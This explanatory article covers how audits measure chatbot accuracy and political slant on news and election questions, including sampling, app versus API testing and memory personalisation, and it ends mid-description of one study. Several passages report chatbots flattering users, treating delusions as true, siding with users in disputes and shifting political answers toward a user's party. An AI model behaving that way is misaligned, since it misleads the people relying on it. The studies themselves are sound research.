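# Factual accuracy and political neutrality of chatbot answers to news and political questions

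## How an audit of chatbot answers works

An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude or Grok, is a program that answers questions typed in ordinary language. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from August 2026 in which 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Among people who ever get news from chatbots, 57% said they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. The 57% reflects only errors that people noticed, and the ones they missed are presumably more troublesome.

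An audit tries to catch both factual errors and political bias by putting set questions to a chatbot and grading the answers by a stated procedure. Broadcasters, universities, campaign groups, newspapers and AI companies have all published audits on news and politics. Their results range from over 90% correct to 90% flawed, often for similar systems in the same year. Much of that spread comes from the design of the tests, so it helps to know how a chatbot produces an answer and how an auditor scores it.

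### From question to answer

Every chatbot runs on a language model. Its makers train the model on a very large amount of text until it is good at predicting how a text continues, then train it further to give useful replies. The training text ends at a cutoff date, so the model has no information about later events from its training. If a governor resigned last week, the training text still describes the governor as being in office.

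When a user types a question, the company places a system prompt before it. This is a set of standing instructions to the model that might cover tone, today's date, when to search the web and how to handle elections. ("Prompt" alone means the text that someone sends to the chatbot, including the question.) For current events, most chatbots now add a step called retrieval. The model writes a search query, a search engine returns a list of pages, and the software passes text from some of those pages to the model. The model then writes an answer from this material and its training, usually with links as citations.

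Retrieval greatly reduces the cutoff problem but causes other errors. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Mirac Suzgun and James Zou describe asking six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories in February 2026. Language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the same theme with different facts. For instance, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but one chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. When the chatbots found the right page, they nearly always took the right answer from it.

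Chatbots have more trouble with news and politics than with most subjects. The facts change, sometimes within hours, and outdated versions stay on the web beside the new ones. Election rules also vary by place. The United States has more than 10,000 election jurisdictions, according to Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge*, so a statement that is true in one place can be false a few miles away. And some questions have no answer that all sides accept. A chatbot can look up a registration deadline, but whether a tariff was good policy depends partly on what a person values, and a web search will turn up conflicting views.

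### Five choices, and one question about a deadline

Anyone designing an audit has to decide which questions to ask, which system to test, how to collect the answers, what standard to grade them by, and which figure to publish. An invented example shows how much each decision affects the result.

In a state we will call Franklin, residents can register to vote by post until 6 October, online until 20 October, and in person up to and including election day, 3 November. The online deadline was 13 October until the legislature changed it this spring. A user asks a chatbot for the deadline to register in Franklin. The chatbot replies that the election is on 3 November, that online registration closes on 20 October, that the form is on the state's election website, and that nobody can register after 20 October.

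Small changes to the question would have changed the result. If the auditor had asked only for the online deadline, "20 October" would have been a complete answer, and the false statement at the end might never have appeared. If the auditor had written "I missed the deadline on the 20th, so how do I register for next time?", the question would have contained a false premise (an untrue assumption), and the auditor would have been testing whether the chatbot corrected it. The choice of states also matters, because a chatbot has little to get wrong about a state with one deadline for everybody. ISD, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, collected 2,400 prompts and answers covering ten states, which it selected partly for recent rule changes, pending litigation and past controversy over how they ran elections. Selecting states this way is sensible for finding errors, but the resulting error rate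 is a poor estimate of how often an average voter gets a wrong answer.

The auditor next chooses which system to test. "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" each refer to a family of products, and an auditor can either type questions into the consumer app or have software query a model directly through an API, the programming interface that companies offer to developers. API tests often run without web search. The model then has to answer from its training data, so if its cutoff is before the spring, it will give 13 October as Franklin's online date, while the app, which searches the web, gives the 20th. Two auditors could therefore honestly report different results under the same brand name.

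How auditors collect the answers can reverse the verdict. Chatbot answers vary from one run to the next. If an auditor asks about Franklin ten times, perhaps seven answers will mention in-person registration and three will deny that it exists; an auditor who asks once will record one or the other by luck. The date of the test also matters, since 13 October was the right online date until the law changed. The handling of refusals matters too. If the chatbot declines to discuss elections and sends the user to the state's website, an auditor can score that as a failure, count it as a good answer, or drop it from the total, and each choice produces a different percentage.

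Graders then mark the answers, often against an answer key that the auditors fixed in advance. The chatbot's answer for Franklin passes if the key is "20 October" but fails if the key lists all three routes. A grader could also ask what a voter would do after reading the answer. This is the strictest test here, because a person who reads it on 25 October would stay at home when they could still have registered in person. A similar error appeared in January 2024, when the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, tested five chatbots. Nevada has allowed same-day registration since 2019, but Fortune (2024) reported that four of the five wrongly stated that voters there could not register in the last weeks before an election. Newer models have since replaced all five.

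Finally, the auditor chooses a summary figure. The claim-level error rate is the share of checkable statements that are false. The Franklin answer contains four checkable statements, one of which is false, so its claim-level error rate is 25%. The answer-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one false statement, so the whole Franklin answer counts as wrong. If every answer in an audit were like this one, the auditor could truthfully publish either "75% of statements accurate" or "100% of answers contain an error".

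### What a figure measures, and for whom it holds

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. When a chatbot gave 10% for India's sailors, Suzgun and Zou marked it wrong because the figure in the BBC article was 7%, although the commonly cited figure is 10–12%. Their test measures how well a chatbot recovers the details of a particular BBC story, which overlaps heavily with being right about the news but is not identical to it. Their main test was also multiple choice, and accuracy fell by 16–17 percentage points when the chatbots answered freely. Ordinary users do not supply a list of options, so the high scores in the main test probably overstate how accurate the chatbots are in ordinary use. The models ranked the same in both formats, so the test is a better guide to which chatbot did best than to how often any of them is right.

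External validity is whether a result holds outside the test, for real people and the questions they ask. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), written by researchers at Princeton, criticizes the external validity of many political audits because they query models through an API, while the public uses apps that add system instructions, search tools and sometimes a memory of the user's earlier conversations.

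An audit's questions can be unrepresentative too. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who examined two collections of real queries, one from Grok and one from ChatGPT. Between 5 and 18% of the queries were political. People asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for judgments, such as whom to vote for. An audit that consists mostly of requests for voting advice may still be worth doing, since a rare question can matter a lot to the person asking it, but its average score does not describe the typical political conversation.

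### How many people ask

Estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election information run from 8% to 40%. The low figure is from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). It is the share of 5,273 adults surveyed by Pew between 12 and 18 October 2026 who said they were using chatbots for information related to that year's elections. The high figure is from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center. The Algorithms+Elections Project compares the two and attributes the difference to how the question is asked. Pew's sampling error, 1.5 points either way, is far too small to explain it.

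Other polls from 2026 suggest that wording can change the results. In April, 56% of the 1,000 adults in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally. "Politics" covers far more than one election, and even occasional use rules out answering "never". In May, 15% of registered voters polled by Change Research expected to seek political information from chatbots, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026). The meaning of "AI" matters as well. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 49% of adults use chatbots but 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so a question that covers summaries includes people who have never opened a chatbot. The gap between 8% and 40% is most likely due to some mixture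 of a broader topic, a longer period and a wider definition of AI.

Pew's surveys on news show how much wording can affect answers. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users a yes-or-no question about whether they ever used chatbots to get news, and 13% of all adults said yes. Haner reports answers on a scale from "often" to "never", where 25% of adults chose something other than "never" in 2025 and 35% did in August 2026. It is unlikely that actual use fell from 25% to 13% and then rose to 35% in that time. More probably, people who answer no to a yes-or-no question will choose "rarely" when it is an option.

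The 8% is still too large for the Franklin question. The local news site Fingerlakes1.com gives Pew's breakdown in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Among people who used chatbots for election information, 76% wanted candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read. Forty percent asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail, and the same share wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. Forty percent of 8% is about 3% of adults, or several million people. The breakdown is based on 427 respondents, with a margin of error of 5.7 points.

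### Who runs the audits

Almost everyone who audits chatbots has a stake in the result. That stake is more likely to affect their choice of questions and grading standard, where they have the most freedom, than their counting.

Of the groups that audit chatbots, news publishers are the best equipped to notice when a chatbot gets a story wrong, but they also have the most direct conflict of interest. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) project, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries had professional journalists grade more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The conflict arises because chatbots draw on publishers' work and compete for their readers. Stanford HAI notes that the BBC, whose earlier study the EBU project extended, has threatened legal action against AI companies that scrape its content without permission.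 News executives in a 2026 Reuters Institute survey expected to lose 43% of their Google search traffic over three years.

Companies that sell evaluations or ratings of AI systems can use bad results to advertise their services. Forum AI, the evaluation company behind the figure of 90% flawed, had experts judge more than 12,500 answers from four chatbots. It counted factual errors, a clear partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets as flaws. The newsletter writer anchorchange, who publicised the result in *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, discloses being one of those experts.

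AI laboratories have the opposite incentive. They can test unreleased models and know exactly which system prompt was in use, which outsiders usually don't. They also decide which of their results to publish. Their statements on elections can also serve as lobbying. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) includes the company's endorsement of two Senate bills, one on deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates and one on guidance for election offices. Academics usually have no product to defend, but their careers depend on publication, and startling results get more attention than dull ones.

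Campaign groups often want voters to do something in particular, which can affect what they count as a good answer. The States United Democracy Center, which supports state election officials, regards a state's official website as the best source of voting information, and it faulted ChatGPT and Google's AI for directing voters there less than half the time. An auditor checking only whether dates were correct would have had no reason to count those referrals. Other groups pay someone else to do the testing. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, present an audit of 151,872 answers from seven AI products. Innovating for the Public Good hired the firm Dewey Digital to do the analysis and wrote the headline itself.

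## Which questions are asked

An error rate is an average over a set of questions, so it describes a chatbot's performance for its users only if the set contains the kinds of questions they ask, in similar proportions.

Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of easy political questions wrong, such as when the polls close, and 42% of hard ones, such as those about this morning's news or with a false premise. (These numbers are invented.) Its overall error rate is 2% times the share of easy questions plus 42% times the share of hard ones.

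| Share of hard questions in the set | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 25% | 12% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 100% | 42% |

The chatbot is the same in every row. A change in the mix of questions can even hide an improvement. Suppose next year's version halves the error rate on both kinds of question, to 1% and 21%, but the auditor raises the share of hard questions from 5% to 25%. The published error rate then rises from 4% to 6%.

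Auditors can avoid most of this problem by publishing a separate rate for each kind of question. Readers can then weight each rate by that kind's share of real use and add up the results, although those shares are hard to find out.

### What people ask about politics

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify what users wrote in 4.30 million public chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025. Politics came up in 3.9% of them. Of the political messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% asked for help with writing, and 11.8% asked the chatbot to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document. Another 9.4% were opinion or argument.

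Zu's broad definition of politics includes questions about how a benefit works or how to complain to a public agency. In WildChat, the largest of the three collections, 18.7% of political conversations were about government services and only 4.8% were about elections and voting. An audit limited to voting questions would therefore cover about a twentieth of those conversations.

These percentages depend heavily on where the conversations come from. In WildChat, a collection of conversations that users of a public ChatGPT service agreed to release, 3.3% were political. In ShareChat, which contains conversations that users chose to publish through a share link, 18.7% were political, and a quarter of the political messages were opinion or argument. People presumably share the conversations they find striking. None of the collections is a random sample of chatbot users.

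Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports a much lower figure. Politics accounted for about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude, based on data Anthropic released on conversations from April and May 2026. The gap is partly due to different counting methods. Zu counts a conversation as political if at least one message is, while Anthropic's data assign each conversation to its main topic. People also use Claude largely for work and homework.

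The two analyses agree much more closely on what people want. Nearly half of the political conversations with Claude ended in an explanation, more than 20% in an analysis or summary, and only 3% in advice or a recommendation.

The mix also changes around elections. Free Systems estimates that holding a primary in May raised politics' share of a state's Claude conversations by about 20%. Zu found that the share of American political conversations in which the user took a stance jumped by 8.5 percentage points when the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. A set of questions that matched real use in March may therefore match it poorly in November.

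Neither analysis gives the share of questions with a false premise, which is needed for the table above. Zu's categories include fact-checking under information seeking. Such questions may not be rare, since most of the election users in Pew's survey wanted to check something they had heard or read. But Pew counted people rather than questions, and someone who checks a rumour may also ask many ordinary questions.

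### Real questions, expert questions and questions from documents

Taking questions from the logs is the most direct way to resemble real use. Real prompts contain typos, missing context and odd assumptions that an auditor would not think to invent. The main drawback is that the auditor is limited to the questions in the logs. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, sorted logged prompts on six political topics by the user's purpose and attitude. The logs contained 324 prompts about artificial intelligence but only four about the conflict between Iran and the US and Israel, because they were too old. Only seven of the 54 groups held more than 50 prompts. Old questions also need new answer keys, since the answer to "who is running for governor?" changes every few years.

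Sampling from a log can further distort the mix of questions. For one of its question sets, *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) drew 250 ChatGPT queries beginning with each of seven question words. This gives "which" as much weight as "how", regardless of how often users ask each, and excludes requests that don't start with a question word. Public forums also provide real questions, but people post there for other people to read, often after a simple search has failed, so forum questions are probably harder than average.

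Experts can write questions that are missing from the logs. An election specialist knows which mistakes could make someone lose their vote and can write the answer key along with the question. For States United's *AI and Elections*, researchers asked about registration, polling places, election dates, mail voting, candidates and the counting of results. In autumn 2025, 6.9% of answers from Google's AI and 8.2% from ChatGPT contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors, but they caution that this result holds only for the questions they asked. The first round covered six states and the second covered three, so the change of states could explain some of the drop.

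Questions written by experts tend to be clear and complete, which users' questions often aren't. Experts also choose the topics they think matter. The Washington Post, for example, asked about hot-button issues, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions*, and a list like that leaves out most of what people ask. Auditors can reduce their own influence by using an existing list, as Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) did in *Polistemics* with the policy statements from official German and Dutch voting-advice questionnaires.

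Experts write questions too slowly to keep up with breaking news, and logs of users' questions are too old to cover it, so auditors derive questions from documents, as Suzgun and Zou did with BBC stories. The facts are too recent to appear in the training text, and the article supplies the correct answers. Language models reduce the work involved. *Characterizing Web Search* had GPT-4o write ten questions that a real person might ask about each of a series of recent regulatory actions.

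The weakness of writing questions from a document is that users don't have the document in front of them. Someone who has just heard about a new rule will ask what it is and whether it affects them. Someone writing questions from the text is more likely to ask about a detail in the fourth paragraph, such as India's share of the world's merchant sailors. Errors on such details are real, but they may be weak evidence of whether the chatbot gets the main point of a story right.

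### Templates and IssueBench

To compare answers across issues, auditors often use templates. A template is a prompt with a gap, such as "write a blog about ...", and the auditor fills the gap with one issue after another. Because the rest of the prompt stays the same, any difference between the answers should come from the issue or from chance.

Templates that researchers invent can be unlike anything a user would type. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes both its templates and its issues from real requests. The researchers started with 1.77 million opening prompts from five collections of chatbot conversations. Removing non-English and obviously irrelevant prompts left 408,100, of which GPT-4 identified 32,100 as political. They then used software to cluster similar prompts and extracted 212 issues from the clusters. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and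 a negative wording, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad".

For the templates, GPT-4 picked out the 8,700 political prompts in which users asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each with a placeholder and removed anything that favoured a side, but kept the users' spelling, including errors such as "poeem". Combining the 3,916 different templates this produced with 212 issues, each in three wordings, gives 2,490,576 prompts.

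In November 2024, Röttger and colleagues ran eight models on a reduced set with 1,000 of the templates. On at least 70% of the neutrally worded issues, each model took a single stance (for, against or neutral) in at least half of its answers. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of these the stance was for or against. The researchers also compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, using voters' views from the website iSideWith. All the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

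IssueBench uses realistic wording but does not reflect how often users raise each issue or use each phrasing. The clusters ranged from 15 to 540 prompts, yet every issue gets the same number of test prompts, and a phrasing that hundreds of users typed counts once. This is reasonable for finding where a model has a slant (a tendency to favour one political side), but an average over all 212 issues does not represent what a typical user would see. IssueBench also covers only writing help, which made up 13.0% of the political messages in Zu's count.

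### Templated against fully synthetic prompts

Chalkidis tried to extend IssueBench to requests for information and for the model's opinion, but found that real prompts of these kinds rarely split into a template and an issue. The alternative is a fully synthetic prompt, which a language model writes from a description of the topic, the purpose and the user's attitude, with some real prompts as examples.

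To compare the methods, Chalkidis chose three policy issues (climate change, immigration and the adoption of AI) and three conflicts (Israel–Palestine, Russia–Ukraine and US/Israel–Iran). Each prompt requested writing help, information or an opinion, and the imagined user was neutral or leaned to one side or the other. There were 50 templated and 50 synthetic prompts for each combination of topic, purpose and leaning, for a total of 2,700 of each type. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the synthetic prompts. Two models released in spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini and xAI's Grok 4.3, answered the prompts through an API, without web access. Three language models acting as judges then voted on where each answer belonged on a five-point scale from −2 (wholly on one side) to +2 (wholly on the other).

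The two methods gave different pictures of the same model. With neutral prompts, GPT 5.4 mini's average score was 0.48 points away from the midpoint when the prompts were templated and 0.07 when they were synthetic. Setting by setting, the methods differed by 0.42 points on average. The largest gaps were on two topics:

| Neutral requests for information | Templated | Synthetic | Direction of slant |
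|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.63 | −0.39 | towards urgency |
| Russia–Ukraine | 0.79 | 0.06 | towards Ukraine |
| Immigration | 0.00 | −0.02 | almost none |

Climate change and Russia–Ukraine accounted for 85% of the total difference between the methods on neutral prompts. Chalkidis reports a similar pattern for Grok 4.3.

The likely cause is the wording inserted into the templates. It has to fit every template grammatically, and phrases that do are seldom neutral. For climate change, the neutral wording was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which implies that a response is needed. For Ukraine, it was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine". Some of the slant that the templates appeared to show in the model was already in the question. When the imagined user took a side, the methods' results differed by about as much, 0.41 points, but in no consistent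 direction.

The score of 0.07 may not be the model's true slant. Chalkidis has evidence that the synthetic prompts are more lifelike than the templated ones. Three people ranked sets of three prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them, and the average rank was 1.25 for real prompts, 1.26 for synthetic ones and 1.53 for templated ones (lower means more lifelike). But there were too few real prompts to measure the model's slant on them, so nobody knows which method comes closer to what users get. A bland question can also produce a bland answer. And since a single model wrote all the synthetic prompts, they all reflect that model's portrayal of partisans. It is therefore safer not to compare slant scores from studies that use different kinds of prompt, even for the same model.

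### Questions designed to provoke failure

Some auditors choose questions that chatbots are likely to get wrong. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asks chatbots about false claims spreading online, using three styles of prompt. An innocent prompt is an ordinary question, a leading prompt treats the claim as true, and a malign-actor prompt is written as if by someone who wants to spread the claim. Critics say the last two are meant to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that this is "a feature, not a bug", because some users have an agenda and some use chatbots to produce propaganda.

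NewsGuard is right that such users exist, and a chatbot that repeats propaganda on request has a fault worth knowing about. But its argument doesn't show that these users are as common in real life as their prompts are in the audit, so the result measures how chatbots respond to such prompts but not how often people send them.

A deliberately hard set of questions can be more informative when it is used to compare sources. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on propaganda claims, and the chatbots failed less often. The standard was arguably stricter for the chatbots, because they could fail by leaving a false premise unchallenged, whereas a search failed only if the relevant links on its first page contained nothing but false information. A voter deciding where to check a rumour can use that comparison,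 even without knowing how common such rumours are.

Mixed sets are meant to cover both ordinary and adversarial use. For ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each state and five adversarial ones about past controversies or disputed claims. A quarter of the questions are adversarial, as in the second row of the invented table. The researchers chose that share, so separate rates for the ordinary and adversarial questions are more useful than one overall rate.

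### How precise the rate is

Any set of questions is also a sample, and another set of the same kind would have given a somewhat different rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. If the answers are independent of each other, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the error rate and n the number of answers. Suppose an audit has 168 answers, as one by NewsGuard did, and 81 of them fail. The rate is 48.2% and the margin about 7.6 points either way.

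However, 168 answers need not mean 168 questions. If the auditor put 24 questions to seven chatbots, the answers come in groups of seven, and the answers within a group tend to succeed or fail together. A false claim that has filled the search results will mislead several chatbots at once, so the seventh answer to a question adds less information than the first. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a correction for this, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models. The effective sample size is

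n / (1 + ρ(m − 1)),

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers to the same question. If we assume a correlation of 0.5, the 168 answers are worth 168 / (1 + 0.5 × 6) = 42 independent ones. The margin doubles to about 15 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 63%.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the margin depends on it. At 0.2, the margin would be about 11 points. At 1, all seven chatbots would always pass or fail together, so the audit would be only as informative as 24 independent answers, with a margin of 20 points. An auditor who has the individual answers can calculate the correlation instead of assuming it. When Miller made a similar correction on three standard tests with related questions, the margins grew by factors of 1.1, 1.9 and 3.

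Even the corrected margin is probably too narrow for so few questions. The formula with 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on that theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard corrections of this type, and there are 24 here.

Asking more questions reduces the margin of error but does not correct a poor mix of questions. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a set of 3,136 prompts, enough for a margin of under two points even if its four chatbots always failed on the same prompts. But the set mixes politics with healthcare, education and consumer questions, so its overall rate is not the rate for politics alone.

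Asking every chatbot the same questions makes comparisons between them fairer. If two chatbots each fail about 48% of 24 questions, each failure rate has a margin of error of 20 points. If they had answered different questions, the margin on the difference between them would be about 28 points. With the same questions and a correlation of 0.5 between their results, it falls to about 20, because neither chatbot can get an easier set by chance. That is still too wide to separate a chatbot that fails 40% of the time from one that fails 55%.

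## Which version of a chatbot is tested

A margin of error applies only to the system the auditor tested, and two people with the same app may be using different systems. Two neighbours in Franklin, the invented state from earlier, could ask ChatGPT for the registration deadline on the same evening and get answers from different models. One uses the free app, which replies at once. The other pays for a subscription, has turned up the reasoning effort (how long the model works on a problem before it replies) and has a year of past chats that the app can draw on. The app may search the web for only one of them. If OpenAI replaces the models next month, both answers may change.

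There is some evidence that price matters. ISD tested six models that consumers get by default, and *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that models that cost less per query tended to give less complete answers. ISD concluded that voters who don't pay for premium models are more likely to get incomplete or inaccurate guidance. That is plausible, but the models came from several companies, so they differed in much more than price. A direct test would put the same questions to the free and paid versions of one chatbot.

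### The app and the API

Many auditors use the API because software can send it thousands of questions cheaply, but the apps and their website versions can behave differently.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the answers that seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave on their websites with those from the closest matching API models. Between March and May 2026, they sent each question to both within seconds. They created new accounts, turned off memory, and opened a fresh browser and a new chat for every question. They also turned off web search or, for Gemini, which had no such switch, told the model not to use it. The questions came from nine standard tests on subjects such as mathematics, general knowledge and social bias.

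All seven systems scored lower on the website than through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The gap was widest for GPT 5.4 Thinking, at 4.6 points, which is about the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both ran through the API. Gaps on single tests were sometimes much larger. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API on a test of whether a model takes the user's side in a personal dispute no matter who is at fault.

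The gap between API and website results can also change which system scores higher. On the social bias test, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). API and website rankings were closely correlated (0.96) on a test where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but barely correlated (0.11) on one where every system scored between about 92% and 96%. So an API audit can probably distinguish a good system from a bad one, but it doesn't reliably show which of two good systems is better.

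Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the website. They added published system prompts that had been extracted from the products. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the website's but barely changed the accuracy gap. Differences in how randomly the model picks its words or how long it reasons did not explain the gap either. The companies may run different versions of a model on the website and in the API, but outsiders cannot check this.

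The 3.4-point gap does not necessarily apply to political questions, since the tests were general and ran without search. With search on, the gap could well be larger, because the app and the API may find different pages. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that ChatGPT's app showed mostly editorial and review sites, while its API showed more manufacturer and brand sites. Gemini's API showed far more social media and community pages than its app. If the app and API also cite different sources for political questions, an audit of cited sources that uses the API will describe a different mix from the one app users see.

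Versions of a chatbot can differ even more in long conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to a user who is sinking into conspiracy theories or delusions. They used 14 opening messages on subjects such as vaccines, UFOs and weather control, and had another language model, Kimi K2, play the user for 20 turns. They ran each opening on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, in the app and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Research assistants copied and pasted every app message by hand. Two assistants and GPT-5 then marked each reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They rated the strength of each behaviour from 1 to 3.

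ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the app, and the app suggested outside help 40 times as often as the API did. ChatGPT-5 did somewhat worse in the app, but the difference was smaller. An auditor therefore can't correct API results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. An API audit would also have exaggerated the improvement from one model to the next. In the app, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as ChatGPT-5, while the API results imply a ratio of about six or more.

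The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each combination and the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 on the overall scores). Kirgis and colleagues also tested conspiracy talk, which overlaps with political misinformation, but the results are weak evidence of whether a chatbot gets a polling date right.

### Different answers to the same question

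Answers vary between runs because a language model picks its words partly at random. Wang and colleagues asked every question five times. Two runs gave the same result, both right or both wrong, 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time on the website.

Those averages can hide questions on which the result is close to a coin toss. If a chatbot has probability p of answering a question correctly, two independent runs agree with probability

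p² + (1 − p)².

For an easy question with p = 0.99, two answers will agree 98% of the time. For the Franklin question, where seven answers in ten mentioned in-person registration, two answers will agree on whether to mention it 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09). A test with mostly easy questions will therefore show high overall agreement, even if the chatbot is inconsistent on the few hard ones.

Asking a question repeatedly also helps to find rare errors. Suppose a chatbot wrongly denies that in-person registration exists in one answer out of ten. An auditor who asks once has a 10% chance of seeing the error. Asking ten times raises the chance to 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and reaching 95% requires asking 29 times. If the chatbot has millions of users, this error would still mislead many people.

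### Memory and the person asking

Chatbot apps increasingly carry facts about their users from one chat to the next. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, trace this to 2024, when OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT. Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI and others followed. Auditors usually test chatbots without an account or with one that has no chat history, which makes their results easier to repeat but less like what a regular user sees.

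The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton used real users' ChatGPT accounts for its field audit. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the last days before the midterm elections, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants first described their politics in a survey that the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their accounts. Political scientists chose the questions, which covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. One question was "How have the tariffs affected the country?"

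The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants read the answers before sharing them and could hide anything personal. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, then rated each answer's slant from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge saw the four answers together, in random order, without knowing which ones had used memory. (How far AI judges can be trusted is a matter for the section on checking answers.)

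The researchers needed two answers under each setting because ChatGPT's answers to a question vary even under the same setting. If its answers to a question score 0 half the time and −1 the other half, whatever the memory setting, two answers will differ by half a point on average even though memory has no effect. Testing more users would not remove that half point, because the size of a gap is never negative and so the gaps cannot cancel out. If answers with and without memory differed by 0.6 points on average, only the extra 0.1 could be due to memory.

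In the real data, an answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did. That is roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale, which spans six points. The effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

Memory also moved answers towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points, though the evidence for this is weaker (p < 0.05). These shifts went in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, so they would largely cancel in an average over both groups. An audit from an empty account could therefore get ChatGPT's average slant about right and still miss that the two groups receive slightly different answers.

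The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came with memory on, but two cases are too few to show that memory caused them. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources cited. Memory had the most effect on questions about news.

Some answers can change a lot even when the average change is small. In one published example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to support for the Senate. The answer without memory scored 0, and the one with memory scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Individual answers also vary by chance, so memory may not account for the whole difference.

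The researchers call their analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. Their participants agreed to install an extension that reads their chats, so they may not be typical users. ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off, so the comparison may miss part of the effect of personalisation.

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, took the opposite approach and built an artificial setting in which only the memory changed. In early October 2026, six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, answered five questions about the midterms. For each question, every model received the same ten search results: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one article with a false claim or conspiracy theory. The memory was either empty, as a control, or held one of nine sentences about the user,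 such as "The user identifies as a Republican." One of the nine was a placebo about a houseplant. Hagar ran each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 answers.

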